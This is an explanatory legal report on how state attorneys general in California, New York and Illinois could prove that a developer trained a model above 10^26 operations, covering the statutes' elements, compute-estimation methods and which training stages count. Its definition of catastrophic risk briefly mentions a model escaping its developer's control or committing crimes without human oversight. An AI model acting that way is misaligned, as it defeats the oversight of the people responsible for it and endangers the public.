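# How state attorneys general could prove that an AI developer crossed a training-compute threshold

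## What must a state attorney general prove?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform in training an artificial intelligence model. During training, large numbers of chips process huge quantities of text, images or other data and gradually adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, until the model produces useful output. Each adjustment takes many multiplications and additions, and each of those counts as one operation, which engineers call a FLOP (floating-point operation). Training compute is the count for the whole of training, not the number of operations per second.

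California, New York and Illinois all set a legal threshold at 10^26 operations. A chip that performed a quadrillion operations every second would take about 3,200 years to reach that total. A hundred thousand such chips at full speed would take less than twelve days, so in practice only companies with very large data centers reach it. Lawmakers use the threshold as a stand-in for capability, because developers have generally made models more capable by using more computing to train them. The number mirrors the threshold in Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on AI, as the law firm McDermott notes in *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. That order required developers of models that size to report to the federal government. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, but the threshold remained in use.

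### The three laws

California acted first. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and most of it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review.

New York enacted its Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, the RAISE Act, in 2025 and rewrote it in March 2026. The rewritten text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the 2025 article and replaces it with definitions that follow California's almost word for word. The new text takes effect on 1 January 2027. Several law-firm pages still describe the repealed version as current. The new definitions omit that version's test based on $100 million of training cost and its clause on distillation, the training of one model on the output of another.

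The latest of the three is the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster. It too takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the safety-framework and audit duties start on 1 January 2028, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The sections on transparency reports and incident reports give no later date, so they appear to bind developers from 1 January 2027.

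The common subject is catastrophic risk, which broadly means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or the model's escape from its developer's or user's control. The largest developers must publish and follow a framework for managing these risks. They must regularly send the state summaries of the risks from their internal use of their models. They must also publish a transparency report when they release a new model, report serious safety incidents, and avoid misleading statements about any of these matters.

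| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Compute line | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Revenue line for penalties | More than $500 million, with affiliates | Same | Same |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
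| Required link to the state | None stated | Developed, deployed or operating there at least in part | None stated for the act as a whole |

As of the end of November 2026, no federal statute, executive order or court ruling had displaced any of these laws. For a year the main federal attempts to override state AI laws had been an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement, as Broadband Breakfast reported in *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The order, signed on 11 December 2025, directed the US attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a statement under which federal regulation would impliedly preempt a law like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict. Colorado rewrote that act in May, before any court had ruled on suits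 from xAI and the Justice Department, so the federal theories remain untested. Congress could still displace the state laws. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill that Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) dates to 23 July, would bar new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting, which make up most of what the three state laws cover. But Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September, and one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, Lori Trahan, now wants it to leave more protective state laws standing. If Congress does pass a preemptive statute, section 5(e) of SB 53 makes that act inapplicable to the extent that federal law preempts it.

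### The elements of a penalty case

No provision in any of the three laws forbids a developer to exceed 10^26 operations. Crossing the line only brings other duties into play. An attorney general's complaint will therefore be about a missing report, say, or a false statement, and the compute figure comes in as a fact that the state must establish before there is any duty to breach. Reading the definitions and the penalty clauses together, a case has these elements:

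1. The model is a foundation model, meaning one with a broad training data set, general output by design, and adaptability to a wide range of distinctive tasks.
2. Its training used more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The count includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification.
3. The defendant trained the model, or began to.
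4. The defendant and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year.
5. The defendant breached one of the duties that the penalty clause lists.
6. In New York only, the development, deployment or operation of the model took place at least partly in the state.

The foundation-model element should be easy to prove for a general-purpose chatbot. It could matter for a developer that uses enormous computing power to train a narrow model, such as one that only forecasts weather. A model must meet all three parts of the definition, so crossing the compute threshold does not by itself bring a specialized system under the law.

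The charge determines which model's compute the state must prove. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model (a foundation model above the compute threshold) or a substantially modified version of one. If a company admits that its flagship crossed 10^26 operations, it is plainly a frontier developer. But if it then releases a second, smaller model without a report, the state must still show that the second model also crossed the threshold. A charge that the company never published a safety framework is easier to prove in this respect, because one qualifying model is enough to create that duty.

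A state attorney general need not prove that the developer finished training the model. California's SB 53 defines a frontier developer to include a person who has "initiated the training" of a frontier model, and the definition extends to computing power that the person "intends to use" (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). New York uses the same wording. Illinois covers a person who trains or initiates the training of a frontier model, but omits the "intends to use" language.

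The penalty clauses list much the same breaches: failing to publish or transmit a required document, making a prohibited false statement, failing to report an incident, and failing to follow the developer's own framework. Illinois also penalizes failing to obtain the annual audit.

The good-faith exception applies only to the ban on false statements. It protects a statement that a developer made in good faith and that was reasonable in the circumstances. No similar exception protects a developer that published no report because it honestly miscounted its training compute. An honest mistake would still presumably lower the penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation.

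The ban on false statements also does not clearly cover compute. It applies to statements about catastrophic risk, about the management of that risk, and (for large developers) about compliance with the framework. A company that falsely announces a training run of 5 × 10^25 operations has not obviously said anything about catastrophic risk. A state could argue that the announcement was a claim about how the company manages risk, but the text does not readily support that reading, and neither does any reported decision. Besides, the ban binds only frontier developers, so the state would have to prove the true figure anyway.

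Section 1425 sets out New York's territorial element. Offering a model to users in New York would probably satisfy it, since operating there "in whole or in part" is sufficient. New York also exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research on AI, along with Empire AI, a research computing consortium. California's SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a developer's contract with the federal government. The states also allow a developer to meet some duties by following a federal rule that a state agency has designated as equivalent, but a company cannot rely on this option unless it has first declared to the agency that it is using it.

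As far as the texts show, the state bears the burden of proof on all of this, because none of the three laws makes a developer prove that it is below the threshold. California's SB 53 does shift the burden in retaliation suits. Once a safety employee shows that protected whistleblowing contributed to a punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way regardless. The Legislature wrote no similar rule for coverage, so it most likely left coverage to the usual civil standard, under which the attorney general must show that the model more likely than not crossed 10^26 operations.

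### The revenue line and the size of the penalties

These civil penalties are available only if a developer meets both the compute and revenue thresholds. Section 22757.15 of SB 53, section 1427 of the RAISE Act and Section 25 of the Illinois Act impose them only on a "large frontier developer." A company with $300 million in revenue that trains a model above the compute threshold is a frontier developer, but not a large one. It must publish a basic transparency report and report critical safety incidents, and it may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis of SB 53, developers that meet only the compute threshold owe a high-level transparency report, and those that also meet the revenue threshold owe the framework as well. Even with conclusive proof that the $300 million company crossed the compute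 threshold, an attorney general could not collect penalties under those sections. The three acts leave duties and remedies under other laws intact.

Revenue should be much easier to prove than compute because companies already calculate it for tax authorities and investors. The parties could still dispute what to include. None of the laws defines gross revenue or limits it to AI sales or sales within the state, so the term most naturally covers everything the company earns anywhere. It also includes the revenue of affiliates, meaning any person that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it. A small laboratory inside a large technology group therefore exceeds $500 million through its parent's revenue. A minority investor's revenue counts only if the investor controls the laboratory, and the laws don't define "control".

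The test is also based on the developer's revenue in the previous calendar year. A developer that earns $400 million in 2026 and $900 million in 2027 is not subject to the penalty clauses at any point in 2027, however large a model it trains that year, but becomes subject to them on 1 January 2028. An attorney general therefore has to establish the date of the breach and the developer's revenue in the calendar year before it.

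The penalties are modest for companies of this size. California's cap of $1 million per violation is 0.2 percent of the revenue of the smallest company that could owe it. New York and Illinois allow up to $3 million for each violation after the first. How quickly penalties could add up depends on what counts as one violation, which none of the laws settles. A missing transparency report might count as a single violation or, on a more aggressive theory, as one for every model released without it. In California and Illinois, only the attorney general can sue. New York's act authorizes the attorney general to sue and bars private parties from suing under it.

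### Silence as the starting point

No official in any of the three states has the job of deciding which developers the law covers. California's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and summaries of internal risk assessments, but SB 53 gives it no power to declare that a company is a frontier developer. The state's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year, with its first recommendations due by 1 January 2027. Those recommendations concern the law's wording, not any company's status, and the Legislature would have to adopt them, as the think tank Future of Privacy Forum points out in *California's SB 53*. State offices in New York and Illinois will publish lists of large frontier developers, but the lists will include only those that have filed a disclosure statement.

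Each developer therefore decides for itself whether it is above the threshold. If it thinks it is, it publishes its documents and files its reports. Otherwise, it does not have to certify that it is below the threshold, give a compute figure, or explain how it arrived at one. None of the acts requires a developer to calculate its training compute or to keep the records that would let someone else calculate it. All three contain a five-year retention rule, but the rule covers only the unredacted versions of documents that a developer has published with redactions, and a developer the law does not cover has published none.

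Outsiders cannot easily tell why a transparency report is missing. The model may have been trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. It may have used more but not yet been released outside the company, in which case no transparency report is due (though a large developer would still have to produce a framework and the internal-use summaries). Or the developer may be breaking the law. The California Legislature was aware of this difficulty, at least in general terms. It requires the Department of Technology to consider in its yearly review, among other factors, whether parties other than the developer can verify that a model is covered.

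No reported case has yet depended on whether a developer crossed the 10^26-operation threshold, but state attorneys general are already suing AI companies on other grounds. On 15 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) presents the suit as a case about cybersecurity incidents, not about how many operations OpenAI had used.

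## How is training compute calculated?

None of the three state laws prescribes a method for counting operations. Engineers estimate the total either from the size of the model and its training data or from the number of chips and how long they ran. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) found no standardized method but thought the details were not critical, because the compute used in the largest runs was growing about fourfold every year. That is fair for a developer several times over the threshold, but for one within 20 or 30 percent of 10^26 operations, the details can decide whether the law applies.

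### Counting from the model

A language model takes in its training text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the computer first runs the model forward to predict what comes next. In this forward pass it multiplies each parameter, or weight, by an incoming value and adds the product to a running sum, which makes two operations per parameter. It then runs a backward pass to work out how to adjust each parameter. That costs about twice as much, because the computer must calculate how the error depends on the parameters and also how it depends on the values passed between the model's layers. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, add these up in the same way: two operations forward and four backward, or six per parameter for every token. This gives the standard formula:

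**training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

Suppose a hypothetical developer trained a model with 350 billion parameters (3.5 × 10^11) on 40 trillion tokens (4 × 10^13). The training compute would be 6 × 3.5 × 10^11 × 4 × 10^13 = 8.4 × 10^25 operations, which is 16 percent below the threshold.

In the formula, "tokens" means tokens processed, so a developer that trains on a 20-trillion-token data set twice has processed 40 trillion. "Parameters" means active parameters, a distinction that matters because many large models are mixtures of experts. In these models, engineers divide part of the model into sub-networks, and a routing component picks only a few of them for each token. The others do no arithmetic for that token, so their parameters don't count. If the hypothetical model stores 2 trillion parameters in all, using that total in the formula would give 4.8 × 10^26, almost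 six times the correct figure. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, uses the formula as the standard approximation and also counts only active parameters for such models.

The formula can be checked against an older model, Llama 3.1 405B, whose details Meta published in July 2024. All 405 billion of its parameters are active. *Compute-intensive models*, a public table of large training runs, multiplies them by 6 and by 15.6 trillion tokens to get 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Meta's paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), gives the same figure for the training budget. Meta may well have used the same formula to set that budget, so the match is only limited evidence that the formula is accurate.

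A more detailed calculation is a better test of the simple formula, which leaves out part of the work of attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the others in the same text. Erben and colleagues report that a count including this work comes to 4.06 × 10^25 for Llama 3.1, about 6 percent more. A layer-by-layer formula from the chipmaker NVIDIA gives about 9 percent more per token than the simple one. Adding 9 percent to the hypothetical developer's total would bring it to 9.2 × 10^25, still below the threshold. But the omitted work grows with the length of the text, so the fuller calculation would be needed for a developer that trained mostly on texts of 100,000 tokens or more. The correction would help the state by raising the total.

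### Counting from the hardware

The other method ignores the model and starts from the machines:

**training compute = chips × peak operations per second × utilization × seconds**

The hypothetical developer used 25,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 120 days, or 72 million GPU-hours. Each H100 can perform about 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second in the 16-bit number format common in training. If the chips had run at full speed for the whole period, they would have performed 2.56 × 10^26 operations.

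That figure is a ceiling, which makes it useful as a first filter, because a run whose ceiling is below 10^26 cannot have crossed the threshold. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, guidance from an industry body of leading AI developers, describes this shortcut of multiplying chip-days by peak speed and suggests hardware-based figures for initial assessments. Here the ceiling is about two and a half times the threshold, so whether the run crossed the threshold depends on utilization, the share of peak speed that it achieved.

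No large training run comes close to 100 percent utilization, because chips wait for data from memory or from other chips, and some calculations cannot begin until others have finished. If an outside expert assumes 40 percent, the estimate is 1.03 × 10^26 operations, above the 10^26 threshold. If the developer's logs show 33 percent, the estimate is about 8.5 × 10^25, which is below the threshold and almost the same as the figure calculated from the model. The estimate reaches the threshold at about 39 percent utilization.

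Without the logs, 40 percent utilization is a plausible guess, but an expert could also defend a much lower figure. Erben and colleagues give a typical range of 20 to 60 percent, which would put this run anywhere from 5.1 × 10^25 to 1.5 × 10^26. *Estimation*, the method notes of Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, gives 30 to 50 percent for large runs. Meta reported 38 to 43 percent for Llama 3.1. In spring 2026, The Information reported that xAI's utilization had recently been about 11 percent, according to a person who saw the number in an internal memo. A researcher at a rival firm called that appallingly low, but said most of xAI's competitors had difficulty passing 40 percent. The 11 percent appears to describe xAI's whole fleet of around 500,000 chips, so it is a poor guide to any single run.

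Logs would narrow the dispute, although a logged percentage is not always an independent measurement. Developers usually report *model* FLOPs utilization. To calculate it, as NVIDIA's instructions show, an engineer divides the operations that the model's architecture should require for each training step by the time the step took and the number of chips, then compares the result with a chip's peak speed. The percentage therefore depends on the parameter count. If a developer understated its parameters, its utilization would also be too low, and both methods would give the same wrong answer. An expert has to find out how the 33 percent was calculated before treating it as confirmation.

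Using the two methods together can also turn a disagreement into a specific factual question that the state can investigate. If the parameter count is right and utilization was 40 percent throughout, the developer must have processed about 49 trillion tokens, not 40 trillion.

### What moves the answer

Small changes in the assumptions carry the hypothetical run back and forth across the threshold:

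| Assumptions | Operations | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware: 16-bit, 40% utilization throughout | 1.03 × 10^26 | Yes |
| Hardware: 16-bit, 33% utilization throughout | 8.5 × 10^25 | No |
| Hardware: 16-bit, 40% while running, a tenth of the time lost | 9.2 × 10^25 | No |
| Hardware: 8-bit, 40% utilization throughout | 2.05 × 10^26 | Yes |
| Model: standard formula | 8.4 × 10^25 | No |
| Model: every forward pass performed twice | 1.12 × 10^26 | Yes |

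Number format can matter as much as utilization. A chip works faster on numbers stored with fewer bits. The H100's peak is 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit format and 1,979 trillion in 8-bit. The state definitions cover "integer or floating-point operations" and don't distinguish by precision, so an 8-bit operation presumably counts the same as a 16-bit one. An expert who assumes the wrong format would therefore be off by a factor of two, apart from any error in utilization. For an 8-bit run on the same chips, the break-even utilization would fall from 39 percent to about 19.5 percent.

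In practice, the gain from 8-bit training is smaller than the peak speeds suggest. When NVIDIA ran Llama 3.1 405B in both formats, utilization was about 54 to 58 percent in 16-bit and 43 to 45 percent in 8-bit, so the 8-bit runs were only a little under 60 percent faster. An expert therefore can't apply a utilization rate measured in one format to a training run in the other.

Some developers mix number formats on the same chips. If the logs don't show how much computation used each format, Erben and colleagues recommend using the chip's peak speed for the shortest one, and accept that this may overstate the total. That is reasonable for a regulator deciding which companies to question, but a plaintiff who has to prove the figure would struggle to defend an assumption chosen because it errs on the high side.

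**Recomputed operations** are harder to classify. Storing every intermediate result of a forward pass takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some results and calculate them again when the backward pass needs them. Repeating the whole forward pass adds two operations per parameter, which raises the 6 in the formula to 8. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) reproduces a formula that uses 8, taken from Megatron-LM, a software system for training large models.

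The chips do perform these extra operations, so a tool that measures hardware activity would register them. With full recomputation, such a tool would show 44 percent utilization where the developer calculates 33 percent. The Frontier Model Forum and the European Commission both leave recomputation out of the total, the Forum because it saves memory without making the model more capable. Whether this developer crossed the threshold would depend on whether the state laws count recomputation. An expert also cannot assume that recomputation took place, since Meta avoided it when training Llama 3.1 on texts of 8,000 tokens.

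**Restarts and downtime** usually matter less, though they can change the result in a close case. Thousands of chips work in step during a large run, and one failure can stop them all. The job then resumes from the last saved copy of the model and repeats the work done since that save. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* records 466 interruptions in 54 days on a system of up to 16,384 chips, 419 of them unexpected. Meta still kept useful training running more than 90 percent of the time. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that chip failures during that run lowered utilization by about 1 percent.

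If the developer averaged its 33 percent over all 120 days, the figure already accounts for the outages, and subtracting them again would understate the total. If it measured 33 percent only while the job was running, the expert must subtract them. Repeated steps can also make the two methods' totals differ, because the hardware method includes them, while the model formula leaves them out if the token count covers only the steps that led to the final model.

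A rental record for 25,000 chips also does not prove that all of them worked on one model for 120 days. Some may have run tests, failed experiments or another model's training, and an expert using only the hardware method cannot distinguish these uses. The number of chips can change during a run, as it did when Meta used 8,192 for part of its run and 16,384 for the rest. An expert then has to calculate each period separately and add the results.

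The two methods usually give similar estimates when all the inputs are known. Erben and colleagues compared them for 23 models in Epoch AI's data and found that the estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4. Where researchers had to guess some inputs, the difference was typically within a factor of two. That is accurate enough to rank models by size, but it would not settle this case, because a factor of 1.4 in either direction puts the hypothetical run anywhere from 6 × 10^25 to 1.2 × 10^26.

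### Current guidance on measurement

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The most detailed official guidance on estimating that number is in an annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). The annex sets out both formulas, lets developers use any method, and counts all operations equally whatever their precision.

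The annex also allows for error. The developer's figure must be, in its best judgment, accurate to within 30 percent of the reported estimate. The European Commission says it allows this margin because precise figures can be hard to get, for example before training is complete. The hypothetical developer's reported 8.4 × 10^25 would be acceptable if the true figure lay anywhere between 5.9 × 10^25 and 1.09 × 10^26. A developer that reports a figure between about 7.7 × 10^25 and the American threshold of 10^26 could therefore have followed the European method faithfully and still have crossed that threshold. The margin does not affect whether the hypothetical developer crossed the European threshold, because its reported figure is more than eight times that threshold. The three state laws contain no such margin, and a court would have to decide what an error range means for the burden of proof.

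The European Commission expects developers to document their method, assumptions and uncertainties, and this documentation may be more useful to a state investigator than the margin. A company that sells a model of this size in Europe should therefore already have a written estimate. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission's summary page, *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, describes them as the interpretation that will guide enforcement. The Commission's enforcement powers, including fines, began on 2 August 2026.

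The Frontier Model Forum's 2024 brief agrees with the Commission on precision and recomputation. It also accepts simplifications that together change the total by less than 5 percent, such as ignoring some minor arithmetic between layers. This covers only shortcuts in the formula, so it is much narrower than the Commission's 30 percent allowance for error in the whole estimate, including wrong guesses about utilization.

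Experts disagree about which method to trust more. The Forum considers the model formula more precise and often preferable. Epoch AI also prefers it when the inputs are known, because hardware estimates usually require an assumption about utilization. Erben and colleagues mainly recommend the hardware method to regulators, because developers guard their architecture and data more closely than their chip counts, and the companies that supply the computing can help confirm the hardware figures. The draft guidance by Erben and colleagues asks for both estimates and takes their harmonic mean, a kind of average that leans toward the smaller number. The harmonic mean of 8.4 × 10^25 and the outside expert's 1.03 × 10^26 is about 9.2 × 10^25. In a lawsuit, though, finding out why the two figures differ would be more useful than averaging them.

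South Korea is the closest foreign parallel because its AI law also uses a threshold of 10^26. According to the Korean law firm BKL, government guidelines there cover when to assess the total, what to include and how to calculate it. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, a law-firm summary of the September 2025 drafts, lists three accepted approaches: theoretical estimation, empirical or statistical estimation, and hardware logs. These guidelines are not binding even in Korea. An expert witness in an American case could cite them only by analogy, to show how another government measures training compute.

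## Which computing does the law count?

The hypothetical developer used 8.4 × 10^25 operations for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Suppose it also used 1.0 × 10^25 for post-training (fine-tuning and reinforcement learning) and 0.8 × 10^25 to generate synthetic data (training material written by another of its models). Pretraining and post-training total 9.4 × 10^25, which is below the threshold, but including the synthetic data brings the total to 1.02 × 10^26, which is above it. Even if the state and the developer agreed on all three numbers, the outcome would depend on whether the law counts the computing used to generate synthetic data.

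### The counting clause

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use the same sentence to define which computing counts, as shown in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's rewritten text. The total "shall include" the operations used in "the original training run". It also takes in any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, along with other "material modifications" that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model".

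The clause closes a gap in Executive Order 14110, the federal order with the same threshold. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) points out that the order left it unclear whether fine-tuning counted. A developer could have trained a model to just under 10^26 operations, continued training it on general data, and called the second stage fine-tuning. The state clause counts the operations from both stages toward the threshold.

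Researchers had proposed narrower counts. Heim and Koessler wanted regulators to count only pretraining, partly because post-training usually added only about 1 percent more compute and developers repeat it many times. Pistillo and Villalobos would have counted fine-tuning only if it exceeded 15 percent of the original training compute, because they estimated that compute must increase by about 14.4 percent to detectably improve a model. The hypothetical developer's post-training is 12 percent of its pretraining, so either proposal would leave its total at 8.4 × 10^25, but the states adopted neither. A developer might argue that the word "material" sets some minimum for fine-tuning too, but the clause covers "any" fine-tuning, and 12 percent is hard to call immaterial.

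Each side can invoke a rule of interpretation for computing that the clause doesn't mention. Courts usually read "include" as introducing examples, not a complete list, which helps the state. They also tend to limit an open-ended list to things that resemble the examples, which helps the developer. Pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning all adjust the model's weights, so the developer can argue that computing that doesn't adjust them is excluded. The law defines a frontier model as one that "was trained using" more than 10^26 operations, so the count covers one model, not all the computing a company did that year.

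### Failed runs and small experiments

The state can treat a run that crashed and resumed from a saved copy as one "original training run", including the repeated steps. The developer can reply that the lost steps contributed nothing to the finished model. The state has the better argument, since the clause covers computing "for" the run and doesn't require every operation to have been useful.

The computing used in an abandoned run probably does not count if the developer discards the weights and starts again from scratch. The discarded weights were a different model, and the clause refers to "the original training run" in the singular. The state could argue that the failed run was part of what it took to produce the final model, but the European Commission's guidelines on the EU's AI Act let developers exclude computing that improved a model only through lessons that people learned. If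 the developer instead starts the new run from a saved copy of the abandoned model, the earlier computing should count. The Commission expressly includes the computing used to produce reused weights, and under the state clause the saved copy is either part of the original run or a preceding model.

An abandoned run could also be enough to bring a company under the law, because the California and New York definitions cover a person who has begun training and "intends to use" enough computing. A company that planned a run of 2 × 10^26 operations and gave up a quarter of the way through may therefore have become a frontier developer on the first day, even if none of that work counts toward its next model. The company would argue that no frontier model ever existed, but that reading would give the words about beginning and intending almost no effect.

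A state would have a weak case for counting the many small models that engineers train to test their settings before a large run. It could argue that the final model depended on these experiments, but each one is a separate model with its own total. The Commission says small experimental runs may come before the large pretraining run, and it starts the model's lifecycle at the large run. It also excludes exploratory research that leads to more efficient training methods.

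### Synthetic data

A model with 350 billion active parameters could generate about 11 trillion tokens of synthetic data with 0.8 × 10^25 operations, assuming two operations per parameter for each token. Those operations would be a large share of the computing used to prepare the new model.

The state would argue that a model "was trained using" all the computing that went into its training, including the computing that generated its synthetic training data. Because the clause only gives examples, leaving synthetic data off the list doesn't rule it out. The law's purpose also supports this reading. If the threshold stands in for capability, it makes little sense to ignore computing that a developer uses specifically to make a model more capable.

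The developer would reply that generating data is not training, because the other model only produced output and its weights did not change, just as when it answers a customer. It would add that it did not apply this work to a preceding foundation model. The developer can also contrast California's law with the EU's AI Act. Recital 111 of that act, an explanatory passage adopted in 2024, expressly lists "pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning" as computing that counts. California's legislators wrote their own list a year later and included fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but not synthetic data.

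That omission is the developer's best textual argument, although it shows only that the Legislature had an example available, not that anyone considered and rejected it. On the wording alone, the developer's reading seems somewhat stronger, and under it the developer would win the hypothetical case at 9.4 × 10^25. If a court first adopted the state's reading in a penalty case, the developer would probably also argue that it had no fair notice of that reading.

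If a court agreed with the state, it would still have to decide how much of the computing used to generate synthetic data to count. To show that the developer crossed the threshold, the state needs the court to count more than 0.6 × 10^25 of those 0.8 × 10^25 operations, or over three-quarters. Developers often generate far more text than they keep. If this developer kept a tenth of its output and the court counted only the computing used to generate that tenth, the total would be about 9.5 × 10^25 operations, which is below the threshold.

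The Commission has answered these points for the European threshold. A developer must count the forward passes that produced synthetic data, including data it later discarded. In the Commission's example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 counts the computing for all 100. The rule does not apply to publicly accessible synthetic data, because developers may be unable to tell it apart from other public data. The hypothetical developer would therefore report about 1.02 × 10^26 operations in Europe if its data set is private and 9.4 × 10^25 if it is public.

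A European filing would be a useful lead for a state investigator, but it would not prove that a model crossed a state's threshold. The Commission asks for the figure to two significant digits, so 1.02 × 10^26 becomes 1.0 × 10^26, which does not show whether the model exceeded 10^26. The figure may also include computing used to generate synthetic data that a state court would leave out.

### The model's own outputs during reinforcement learning

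In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the computer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Generating the attempts requires only forward passes, which take two operations per parameter for each token. Learning from them takes the usual six operations per parameter for each token. A developer could argue that only the learning step modifies the model and that generating the attempts is ordinary use, no different from producing synthetic data.

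This argument is much weaker than the one about synthetic data, because the clause names reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning requires attempts to score, so writing them is part of the process and the operations used are computing "for" reinforcement learning. The Commission does not mention these outputs, but its general rule that developers should count all computing that contributes to a model's capabilities appears to cover them.

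The dispute could still decide the hypothetical case. If all the post-training was reinforcement learning and the model learned once from each token it generated, generating the tokens took two of every eight operations, or a quarter of the 1.0 × 10^25. Excluding those operations would lower the total to 9.95 × 10^25, below the threshold, even if every operation for synthetic data counted. Generation would make up a larger share if the developer discarded many of the model's attempts before the learning step.

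Graders are often AI models themselves. The Commission excludes the computing used to train a grader, because the grader is a separate model. Running the grader on the new model's attempts is closer to "computing for" reinforcement learning, and a state could reasonably include it.

### Distillation and New York's deleted clause

In distillation, a developer trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". The student's own training plainly counts. Running the teacher to produce those outputs raises the same issue as generating any other synthetic data. The remaining question is whether the law also counts the computing used to train the teacher, which may be many times larger than everything else.

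The practical argument for the state, which Curl (2025) makes in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, is that if the teacher's computing never counts, a developer can train a large model, distill it into a small one with similar capabilities, and keep the small one outside the law. Pistillo and Villalobos cite results in which the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60 percent less computing. At that rate, a developer could replace a run of 2.4 × 10^26 operations with one of 9.6 × 10^25.

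The statute's wording favors the developer. A student model has its own weights and its own original training run, so distillation does not naturally count as a modification that someone "applies to" the teacher model. The Commission also excludes the computing used to train the teacher, but it counts the computing used to generate private synthetic data with the teacher.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the version that the legislature first passed, explicitly covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computing for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. According to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, a chart from the Future of Privacy Forum, California at that time added up computing across stages of training, while New York extended its law to smaller models derived from large ones. The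 2026 rewrite of New York's law removed the distillation rule and inserted California's counting clause.

A developer would argue that the legislature had a distillation rule and chose to give it up. The developer could add that the rule would have been unnecessary if the ordinary 10^26 test already counted the teacher model's computing. That second argument is not conclusive, because the old test also required the final training run's computing to cost more than $100 million. Many distilled models would have failed that requirement, so the separate rule would have covered models the ordinary test missed, whether or not the 10^26 count included the teacher's computing.

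According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the amendments answered Governor Kathy Hochul's concerns by aligning New York's law with California's. Legislators may therefore have dropped the distillation rule for uniformity, without deciding anything about distillation. That would weaken the inference that they meant to exclude the teacher model's computing, but the law would still lack any words that include it, so a New York court would probably leave it out. The deletion is even less informative about California, whose law never contained such a rule.

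If a company trained the teacher model itself and the teacher crossed the threshold, the company is already a frontier developer, and the student's compute total matters mainly for the student's own transparency report. A company that distills someone else's model may not be covered by the law at all.

### Merged models

Developers can also combine the weights of several models, for example by averaging them. The averaging takes very little computing, so the dispute is over whether to count the training of every model that went into it. Suppose the hypothetical developer made two versions of its pretrained model, used 1.0 × 10^25 operations to post-train each, and averaged the results. If both versions count, the total is (8.4 + 1.0 + 1.0) × 10^25, or 1.04 × 10^26 operations. If only one counts, the total is 9.4 × 10^25. Adding the two versions' full totals would wrongly count their shared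 pretraining twice.

When models are merged, the Commission expressly counts the computing that trained the combined weights. The state clause has no equivalent, but its language covers merging fairly well, because merging is a material change that the developer makes to preceding models, and courts generally let a singular noun cover the plural. The developer would point to the phrase "the original training run" and argue that a merged model has only one predecessor for this purpose. The state's reading is more convincing for merging than for distillation, since the final weights contain the results of both branches.

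### Low-precision and repeated arithmetic

A developer that trains in an 8-bit number format might argue that an 8-bit operation does less work than a 16-bit one and should count for less. Nothing in the state definitions or the Commission's guidelines supports such a discount.

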